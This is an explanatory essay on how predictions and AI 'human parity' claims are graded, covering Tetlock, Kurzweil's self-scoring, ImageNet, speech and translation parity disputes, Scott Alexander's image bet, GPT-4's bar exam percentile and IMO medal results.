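Simon's explanations were common. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability estimates between the 1980s and 2003 from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. These experts typically gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock could check whether events that experts called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. On average the experts did slightly better than chance, and simple formulas that extrapolated recent trends beat them.

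Tetlock also went back to experts after some of the big events they had forecast, such as the fate of the Soviet Union, and asked how far they agreed with various ways of explaining a miss:

- *Right but early.* Quebec hasn't left Canada yet, but it will.
- *It nearly happened.* The Soviet Communist Party would have kept power if the plotters of the 1991 coup had been more competent.
- *The conditions weren't met.* The economic reforms would have worked, but the government never really carried them out.
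- *The right mistake.* It was safer to overestimate the Soviet Union than to underestimate it.

Simon's factor of four is an example of the first defence, and his alibi is an example of the third. Either defence could be true, since the coup might have succeeded and more effort might have produced a chess champion sooner.

Experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed the defences more strongly than those who had been right, and those who had been right rarely volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. An expert who claims partial credit because a coup nearly succeeded should also claim less credit for correct forecasts that a small accident could have spoiled. Tetlock had also asked some experts beforehand how much each outcome would change their confidence in their view of the situation. When the outcome went against them, they changed their minds less than they had said they would. In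 another exercise, he described imaginary discoveries in the Kremlin's archives to specialists, who found more fault with the research methods when the discoveries contradicted their own views.

### Kurzweil's 86%

Ray Kurzweil published a much longer account of his own record than Simon did. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 "partially correct" and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, a figure people have repeated ever since. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calls it "a stunning 86% accuracy rate" in a passage quoted in Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions*.

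Kurzweil had reason to complain about some of his critics. One listed three of his accurate predictions and five supposedly false ones, too few to judge all 147. Another marked him wrong for predicting displays that project images directly onto the eye, but he had predicted only that such displays would exist, and companies were selling them. In an earlier book, he had correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998.

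Kurzweil's "essentially correct" grade is harder to accept. He gave it to 12 predictions that were "only a few years away", on the ground that his book specified decades and not years. It's reasonable to read dates loosely when they are ten years apart, but in 2010 some of these things had not happened yet, so he was counting predictions as correct based on a new forecast that they soon would be. Without these 12 predictions, his score is 78%.

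The rest depends on how he read the words. Take the prediction that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A critic had marked it false, and a commenter on a later independent review also called a version of it wrong. Kurzweil marked it true, for these reasons:

- "Personal computer" should mean any computer that serves an individual, including phones and music players. He thought it unfair to apply the marketing categories of 2010 to a sentence from the 1990s, when a portable computer was a heavy thing that people carried under one arm.
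- People had these devices in shirt pockets and on belt loops, and some wore an iPod nano as a pin. Manufacturers also wove health monitors into underwear and built computers into hearing aids.
- He had said that this would be common, not that all computers would be like it.

The first reason is a good one, since a phone is a computer. The second fails for most of the devices, because a phone in a shirt pocket is not embedded in the shirt. Without the devices that people merely carried or clipped on, only the health monitors and hearing aids remain. These were more or less embedded, but computerised underwear was not common in 2009. No single kind of device was both common and embedded, so the prediction as worded was wrong, though Kurzweil was right about the general trend towards small computers that people keep on their bodies.

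He also used different definitions of "computer" for two predictions, each time choosing the one that favored his prediction. To defend his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counted each core of a multi-core chip as a computer, so that one phone might contain eight. For the clothing prediction, he treated a whole device as one computer.

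### The same book, graded by volunteers

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, published *Assessing Kurzweil the results*, a review of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided the predictions into separate statements and asked volunteers from the online forum LessWrong, rather than Kurzweil, to grade them.

| | Kurzweil | Armstrong's volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 147 | 172 |
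| Grades | entirely correct, essentially correct, partially correct, wrong | true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false |
| Share with the top grade | 78% | a little under a third |
| Share with the bottom grade | 2% | about a third |

Some of this gap comes from the different grading scales. Kurzweil's scale had three grades for predictions that were at least partly correct and one for wrong predictions, while the volunteers' scale had two grades for true, two for false and one in between. A prediction that was mostly wrong could be "partially correct" on his scale and "weakly false" on theirs.

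The two lists also divide the book differently. One volunteer marked "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" false, and then had to mark the next statement, that local roads are still mostly conventional, true. The second statement was true only because nothing had changed. Splitting a prediction into separate statements can help a forecaster in this way, but it can also hurt, as when one mistaken assumption makes four statements false. Kurzweil's own count also varied. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in another review of the same book, he counted 108 predictions and judged 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct.

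These differences can't account for everything. The volunteers called about a third of the 172 statements true, or about 57. Even if Kurzweil had called all of those entirely correct, the volunteers would still have withheld the top grade from about 58 of the 115 predictions he gave it to, or half. This figure is rough because the lists don't match line by line and volunteers sometimes disagreed with each other. Still, it suggests that Kurzweil and the volunteers disagreed about many predictions, not just the late ones.

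Commenters on Armstrong's review suggested several explanations for the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers'. A sympathetic reader can count a vaguely worded prediction as true when an unsympathetic one would not. Kurzweil seemed to call something "common" if people could buy it, while one commenter would use the word only for things nobody is surprised to see. He may also have thought new products were more widespread than they were, or the volunteers may not have heard of them. If the volunteers' unfamiliarity explains most of the gap, Kurzweil was the better grader. The volunteers also knew whose predictions they were marking, so a cleaner experiment would give strangers his 147 statements without his name, along with the facts about what was on sale in 2009. The existing comparison shows that the 86% depends heavily on who does the grading, but not how much of the difference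 is due to self-interest.

Like Kurzweil, the futurist Andy Hines gave himself high marks. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, he reports that he reviewed forecasts for 2025 that he had helped to make in the 1990s, and judged 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct", for a total of 88%. These marks don't show that either man was too generous, since forecasters with poor records are presumably less keen to publish reviews of them.

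In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers submitted grades, more than half of which were plain "false". This result is not comparable with the 86%, because the predictions were different and Kurzweil had made them twenty years ahead instead of ten. A commenter who looked through the 2019 list thought that the predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology. Computers did not run on carbon nanotubes, but neural networks were in wide use, and people could hold an ordinary conversation through a translation app. The commenter added that many of the software predictions had come true only in the previous few years, so they would have graded worse in 2015.

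## Claims of human parity on benchmarks, 2015–2021

In 2015 AI laboratories began making claims that looked much harder to dispute than the claim that wearable computers were "common" in 2009, because each compared a system's score on a benchmark with a human baseline for the same benchmark. A laboratory could announce *human parity* if its system's score was at least as good as the human baseline. AI has since moved far beyond these systems. The disputes were mostly about the human baseline, which is less reliable than it looks in a table because somebody had to choose a few people and decide how hard they should try.

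### ImageNet

ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, a program made five guesses about each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, and it made an error if none matched the label. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a Microsoft paper, reported an error rate of 4.94% on 100,000 test images, below the 5.1% it used as the human level.

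The 5.1% human error rate came from the contest's organisers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that two people took the test, spending about a minute on each image, with 13 example photographs shown beside each category. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. "Human-level" therefore meant matching the better of two people. GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, had already surpassed the other person, getting only 5.8% of the same 258 images wrong. Karpathy, who built the labelling interface, writes on its web page that "our best annotators" reach about 5.1%, but the organisers report only one who did.

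The margin was also tiny. The better annotator made 76 errors in 1,500 images, and an error rate of 4.94% would have meant 74. With so small a sample, the annotator's true error rate could easily be between about 4% and just over 6%, so the two results were a tie. Kaiming He and colleagues also needed six neural networks working together to reach 4.94%, because their best single network had an error rate of 5.71%. People also do better in groups. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right about all but 2.4%, though this overstates how well the pair would do together, because they never had to agree on an answer.

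The ImageNet organisers attributed 37% of the better annotator's errors to fine distinctions between species and breeds (the list has more than 120 kinds of dog) and another 24% to not realising that the right category was on the list. Most people would not call either a failure of eyesight. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still misidentified everyday objects that any person would recognise.

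In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, Korzekwa dates superhuman performance on ImageNet to 2015. The year may well be right, because the winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014 and was still falling, but the 4.94% error rate doesn't establish it.

Later researchers also found problems with the labels. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) showed five crowd workers per image the answers that the benchmark had counted as wrong. Counting an answer as correct if at least four of the five agreed with it drastically reduced the programs' error rates. A photograph of a plane may be labeled "airliner", for example, but "wing" is also correct. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a finding that roughly 20% of the images have more than one valid label.

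The contest's organisers had estimated that 0.3% of the labels were wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the validation images much more thoroughly and put the figure at about 12%. With labels this unreliable, a lead of 0.16 points is almost no evidence of whether models or people recognise images better. They also report that ImageNet accuracy is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

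### Conversational speech

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that it had built a system that could recognize conversational speech "as well as a person does". "We've reached human parity," said Xuedong Huang, its chief speech scientist. The measure was the word error rate, the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. The recordings came from the two parts of a standard test: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic by telephone, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

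Researchers had long cited 4% as the human error rate in transcribing conversational speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that number to a "personal communication" and decided to measure the rate themselves. Microsoft was already sending audio to a commercial transcription vendor every week, so one week they included the test recordings without saying so. One transcriber typed each recording and another corrected it. Because the transcribers didn't know they were being compared with a machine, the test measured how well they did in their ordinary work.

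IBM, a competitor, doubted the result and commissioned its own transcripts. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three transcribers with good records on past projects listened to the audio three or four times, and then a senior colleague checked their work.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
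| Microsoft's system (February 2017) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, unchecked | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, checked | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues took the best checked transcriber as the human baseline and concluded that nobody had reached parity on Switchboard yet, and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". The Switchboard conclusion depends heavily on the choice of transcriber, since IBM's own system beat one of the three checked transcribers and lost to the other two. On CallHome, even the worst of IBM's transcribers, before any checking, was well ahead of both companies' systems, so the choice doesn't matter. Saon and colleagues suggest that the machines did so much better on Switchboard partly because 36 of its 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, so the systems had already learned their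 voices.

IBM's system beat Microsoft's human figures on both parts of the test, so IBM could have accepted those figures and announced human parity itself. Instead, it published a human baseline that its own system failed to meet. This weakens the charge that IBM raised the bar by choosing careful transcribers and reporting the best of them only after Microsoft had announced a pass. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft also knew that care mattered, since they cite earlier work, on a different test, in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. They accurately describe their baseline as the error rate of a trained professional doing industry-standard work, which is much more specific than "as well as a person does".

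A year later Microsoft Research described the achievement as parity "on the Switchboard conversational speech recognition task", which is closer to what the evidence supported. By then its system had reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as the best human transcriber IBM had tested. In 2026 phones and meeting software routinely transcribe conversations.

### Chinese–English news translation

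In March 2018 Microsoft claimed parity again, this time with professional translators. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) took more care over the claim than most, giving two definitions of parity. Under the intuitive one, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be as good as a human's. Under the second, a measurable version of the first, a machine reaches parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores people give its translations and the scores they give human ones.

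The test went like this:

1. Microsoft took newstest2017, a standard set of 2,001 Chinese sentences from news stories, and paid a vendor to translate them into English without using online translation.
2. Its own systems translated the same sentences. The strongest combined the output of several models.
3. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time. They moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning.
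4. The researchers adjusted for the fact that some workers mark more generously than others, and then tested whether the gap between human and machine could be due to chance.

In the main result, the best system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5. The difference was not significant, so the result met the measurable definition of parity.

That definition is weak because a test can miss a difference that exists. If three people each scored one sentence, almost any two translators would come out at parity. Hassan and colleagues collected at least 1,827 scores per system for the main result, but all of these came from three rounds on a single sample of sentences. They also ran one round on each of three other samples, and in all three the human translation averaged higher than any of Microsoft's systems, by 0.4, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these gaps was significant on its own, and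 the researchers decided not to combine the samples because doing so might distort the adjustment for generous markers. That is a reasonable worry, but three gaps in the same direction should have made them less confident.

Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published all their data, which let two other teams test the claim within months without needing any new translations.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that single sentences were the problem. Microsoft's system translated each sentence without looking at the ones around it, and the crowd workers had judged each sentence in the same way, so they could not notice a mistake that only shows up across a whole article. Läubli and colleagues hired professional translators and showed them the human and machine versions together, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as complete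 articles. Half of the translators saw the Chinese and said which version conveyed its meaning better. The others saw only the English and said which read better. Leaving out ties, they chose as follows:

| Question | Text | Human version | Machine version | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Single sentences | 86 | 103 | No |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | Yes |
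| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 106 | 66 | Yes |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | Yes |

The result in the first row matches Microsoft's. Professionals who judged single sentences for meaning couldn't tell the human and machine translations apart either, and if anything they leaned towards the machine's. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each of these might pass in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps. Microsoft had asked only about meaning. When the professionals judged the quality of the English (the last two rows), they preferred the human translation even sentence by sentence.

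This was a small experiment, with four translators for each question, and they often disagreed. Läubli and colleagues also acknowledge that they expected the human to win, but they reported the result that contradicted this expectation. They stress that their findings don't imply an error by Microsoft, because the two teams had asked different questions.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the "Chinese" sentences in newstest2017 were originally English. The test's organisers had translated them into Chinese so that one set of sentences could serve for both directions, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text. By a standard measure, the vocabulary of the sentences first written in Chinese was about 13% more varied than that of the translated ones.

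Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers then ranked Microsoft's human translation, its machine translation and a version from Google Translate, reading the sentences in order with the surrounding text visible. They ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's system when the original was Chinese, but ranked Microsoft's system slightly higher, though not significantly, when the original was English. On the Chinese originals, the professionals saw a wide gap between human and machine, while the gap the researchers saw was narrower and not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, though still not very much.

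Toral and colleagues then reanalysed the scores that Microsoft's crowd workers had given. For Chinese originals, the human translation led by about five points out of 100. This lead fell just short of significance in an analysis of all the scores (p = 0.06) but was significant in an analysis of the Chinese originals alone. I find this the most striking result of the dispute, because removing the sentences originally written in English changed the verdict without any new translations, raters or scores.

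The human translations weren't especially good either. For a sentence about the Los Angeles Central Library, the vendor's translator wrote "Take a look of the astounding architecture", while Microsoft's system produced "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". Toral and colleagues suspect that the translators were inexperienced or that someone lightly corrected a machine's output. If so, the system did worse than a fairly weak human baseline.

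The verdict reversed because the test changed; the system was the same throughout. Judging sentences one at a time hid the machine's inconsistency, and asking only about meaning gave human translators no credit for writing better English. Crowd workers probably missed subtle errors that professionals caught, and half of the task was easier because the text had originally been written in English. Since parity was defined as the absence of a detected difference, each of these choices helped the machine, although Microsoft had followed what the field considered good practice.

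Before March 2018, few people had insisted on testing with whole articles or text originally written in Chinese, so the critics' standard was partly new. But anyone could check the flaws in Microsoft's published data, and the critics later applied the same standard to others. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined claims from a 2019 translation contest in three language directions. It rejected all of them except parity for English to German, which shows that a machine could meet the standard. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) re-examined Microsoft's data and found that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine's. As of 2026, general-purpose language models translate whole documents at once, so they no longer have the weakness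 that most exposed the 2018 system, which translated one sentence at a time.

### Reading and language understanding

SQuAD, a reading test that Stanford researchers released in 2016, has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Several crowd workers answered each test question, and the researchers measured human performance by marking one worker's answer against the others' instead of holding a separate exam. This gave an exact match 82.3% of the time. In January 2018 a system from Alibaba scored 82.4% and one from Microsoft 82.7%, and Alibaba announced that a machine had outperformed humans at reading comprehension for the first time.

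Many of the human "errors" came from selecting different words rather than misreading the passage. For example, a worker who answered "monsoon trough" when the others had chosen "movement of the monsoon trough" lost the point. The human score of 82.3% therefore largely measures how often people select the same words, and a program can learn the usual choice from thousands of examples. SQuAD's other official score gives partial credit for overlapping words, and on that score people still led Alibaba's system by about 91% to 89%.

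SuperGLUE (2019) combines eight language tasks and has a human baseline of 89.8. Its creators took the human scores for some tasks from earlier studies. For the rest, they gave crowd workers a short training session and had them answer a sample of the questions. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance with a score of 90.3. Microsoft added that the model had by no means reached human-level language understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration.

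Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined both benchmarks and found much the same faults that critics had found in comparisons on images, speech and translation. People had often answered only a small sample of the questions, while systems answered all of them. Some of the official answers were wrong. Papers often didn't explain who the people were or what they had been paid, and they tended to compare the best system with an average of crowd workers. A half-point lead is not meaningful when a comparison has many problems of this kind. Both benchmarks have since reached *saturation*, meaning that top systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

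### Papers and press releases

The researchers can fairly answer some of this criticism by pointing out that their papers stated the limits of their results. Kaiming He and colleagues did so for their image recognition result. Hassan and colleagues wrote that they did not claim their translation result would carry over to other languages or kinds of text, and that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors. If the public believed the results showed more than the papers claimed, the public may have been at fault.

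The 2018 announcement gives some support to this. Microsoft told readers that the system translated "sentences of news articles", named the test set, and quoted a researcher who warned that many challenges remained. Other details changed between the paper and the announcement:

| | Paper | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The result | No statistically significant difference in scores | "the same quality and accuracy as a person" |
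| The raters | Bilingual crowd workers | "outside bilingual language consultants" |
| The test set's original translation | Known to contain errors | "professionally translated" |

Each change makes the result sound firmer. A post on Microsoft's product blog, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), went further by dropping the word "news" from both its headline and its main claim, though it mentioned the news stories afterwards. Microsoft's speech announcement similarly named Switchboard but left out CallHome, where IBM later found machines furthest behind humans.

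The critics of the translation claim stayed within its stated scope, testing Chinese-to-English news translation with sentences from the same test set, so even a perfectly worded press release would not have answered them. The claim holds as the paper worded it, because Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations, and they found none. But professionals in the critics' tests could tell which translation of an article was better, which a reader would not expect after hearing that a machine matches professional translators.

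### Checklists and audits

*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) aims to improve how researchers measure the human performance that models are compared with. Its checklist covers designing a baseline, recruiting people, running the test, analysing the scores and documenting the process. Wei and colleagues applied it to 115 existing baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance.

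*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for testing AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, similarly says that developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Microsoft's translation paper would do poorly on qualifications, since it gives the number of crowd workers but almost no information about their skill.

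Researchers have been slow to change how they report human baselines. Kang and colleagues audited vision benchmarks in 2026 and found that nearly all of those with a human baseline gave a numerical score, but only one reported the resolution of the screen on which people saw the images, even though resolution can affect how well people see them.

Better reporting would not have prevented all of these disputes. The ImageNet baseline was probably the best documented. The organisers had described their two annotators, each one's practice, the interface and the second annotator's 12.0% error rate, and had warned that people needed a lot of training to compete. Other people still quoted the first annotator's 5.1% without these details.

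## Exam scores, medals and dated predictions, 2022–2026

From 2022 on, people often measured AI against tests that outsiders already understood, such as a bar exam, a mathematics competition or a dated bet. A medal or a pass mark looks harder to dispute than a human baseline from two annotators, but claimants still stretched the terms in four cases: an early claim to have won a bet about image generators, GPT-4's rank on the bar exam, a prediction about how much code AI would write, and an announcement about open problems in mathematics. The final result of the image bet and the 2025 Olympiad scores did meet their terms, and people argued instead about what a pass proves.

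### The image bet

In June 2022, image generators could draw individual objects well but often failed to arrange them as asked. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's new DALL-E 2 was liable to put the lipstick on the astronaut. They lacked *compositionality*, roughly the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected ordinary progress to fix the problem, perhaps within months. A commenter named Vitor thought the fix would require a system with a real model of the world, and the two bet $100.

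Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would try five prompts on the best image generator available:

- stained glass: a woman in a library has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
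- 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox, and the fox is wearing lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball

Alexander would choose the generator, which would make ten images per prompt. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement. These terms set a strict standard for a correct image but required little reliability, since a generator that gets a prompt right only one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

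Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. He held another Google model, Parti, to the ten-image limit, although its eleventh image would have given it a third success. He was more generous to Imagen. It refused to draw people, so he replaced every human in the prompts with a robot, then accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because the substitution had made the prompt harder.

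Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of his raters to check the pictures. Surge AI reported that nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. The ten split evenly on the llama, because its "bell" might have been a globe, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. This is a good check, because people who know what a picture should contain may persuade themselves that they see it. Nobody who saw the astronaut and the fox mentioned lipstick. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until June 2025.

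| Date | Generator | Alexander's score | Someone else's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | – |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, later withdrawn | 1 of 5 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | – | 2 of 5 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 (a LessWrong user) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | "clearly won" (Gwern) |

Forecasters also expected an earlier win. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. When Surge AI tested DALL-E 3, one picture failed because the fox in lipstick was floating in front of the astronaut and nobody was holding it. The rule required the picture to be right "in every particular". Even under the written rule, people's counts differed by one success. *Checking in on Scott's composition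 image bet with imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four successes in December 2024, while Alexander, looking back at that model's pictures from the same month, counted three.

GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try in June 2025, and Gwern awarded Alexander the bet. Gwern accepted the basketball as red, making allowance for the yellow tint of the whole picture, although Surge's raters had marked earlier basketballs down for looking orange. Alexander would have won with the other four prompts anyway. Alexander also came to agree with the graders who had ruled against him, and wrote that the earlier models had got some pictures right by coincidence.

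The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but objected to his describing it as a bet on whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

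Marcus kept to the standard he had set in June 2022, when he wrote that success on particular strings of words mattered less than success on the general phenomenon. The bet's terms covered only the strings, and Alexander drew a broader conclusion from the result. But memorisation probably doesn't explain the result, because Marcus also found that GPT-4o could handle a new prompt of similar difficulty, drawing a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it.

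Later models tend to succeed at the tasks Marcus cites as failures. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* described this form of the AI effect in 2022, in which critics find slightly harder tasks each time a bigger model manages the old ones. In June 2025 Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Ten months later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle.

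Alexander conceded in *My Bet* that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong, since engineers could fix every fault a critic found in a primitive chatbot without making it intelligent. But it does mean that a list of current failures is weak evidence about what the next model will do. Marcus now predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Judging that prediction will require deciding how much searching counts as "easy". He has also made a wager with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on more precise terms.

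### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and puts that score at around the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated that GPT-4 was in the top 10% of test-takers.

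OpenAI reported a percentile for GPT-4's bar exam score but didn't say who the other test-takers were, and a percentile means little without that information. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the figure. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, but the people who ran the simulated exam for OpenAI had mentioned an online chart from "a recent exam administration" in a footnote to a draft paper. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and in the one for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

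The trouble is the month. Most people who sit the exam in February are there because they failed in July, and repeaters score much lower. When Martínez changed the comparison group, the same 298 points looked much less impressive:

| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
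| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures for first-timers and for people who passed are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve and inferred its width from published averages and pass rates. His abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile overall among people who passed, instead of the 45th, but his method supports the lower number. Under his assumptions, about 30% of first-timers score below 270, the usual pass mark. GPT-4 beat 62 of every 100 first-timers, so it beat about 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46%.

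*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* also casts doubt on the score of 298 itself. Martínez closely reproduced the multiple-choice result, getting 75.6% of answers right with GPT-4, against 75.7% in the original test. But lawyers on the original team had graded the essays without the official rubric or an examiner's training. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose scores are unknown. If the graders were nine points too generous, GPT-4's essay score would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 24th.

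Not every choice favoured GPT-4, since a better prompt could have raised its reported score on the multiple-choice half of the exam. It got 70.9% of those questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Among people who passed, those results would fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles for that half. The score OpenAI reported lies between the two.

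Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark and only very large errors in the essay grading would change the result. The weaker comparison affected only the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. OpenAI had called its percentiles conservative, which made the mistake worse. Readers who took the figure as a comparison with working lawyers exaggerated it further, since the essays are the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's work, and on those GPT-4 beat only about 15% of the people who passed. GPT-4 was still an enormous improvement over GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers.

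### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who try to solve six problems worth seven points each in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 and 2025, AI developers reported three medal-level scores.

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Lowest score for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
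| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | a version of Gemini | an experimental language model |
| Time | up to three days on a problem | the contest's limit | the contest's limit |
| Problems | people translated them into formal language | official wording | official wording |
| Graders | two prominent mathematicians | the contest's coordinators | three former medallists |

The AI systems that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad worked under different conditions from the human contestants. They had up to three days per problem, and a student given that long might also have won a medal. AlphaProof kept training during the contest on variations of the problems that it generated itself. The score also combined the results of two systems, one for geometry and one for everything else. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International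 Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) disclosed all of this, but not in the headline. Timothy Gowers, one of the graders, nevertheless said that one of the systems' constructions was well beyond what he had thought possible.

In 2025 both companies dropped the extra time and the human translators, which Willison said made the result "much more impressive". Their models solved the same five of the six problems, and each scored exactly the minimum for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The coordinators checked only the proofs, so Google is the public's only source on whether Gemini kept to the time limit and on everything else about how it produced them.

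OpenAI chose its own graders, former medallists who had to agree on each score. Scientific American reported that the system had worked without tools or internet access. OpenAI posted the proofs, so other mathematicians could check the marks. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the organisers had never offered the company official grading of ordinary written proofs. He said they had invited it only to a contest in formal language, which it declined.

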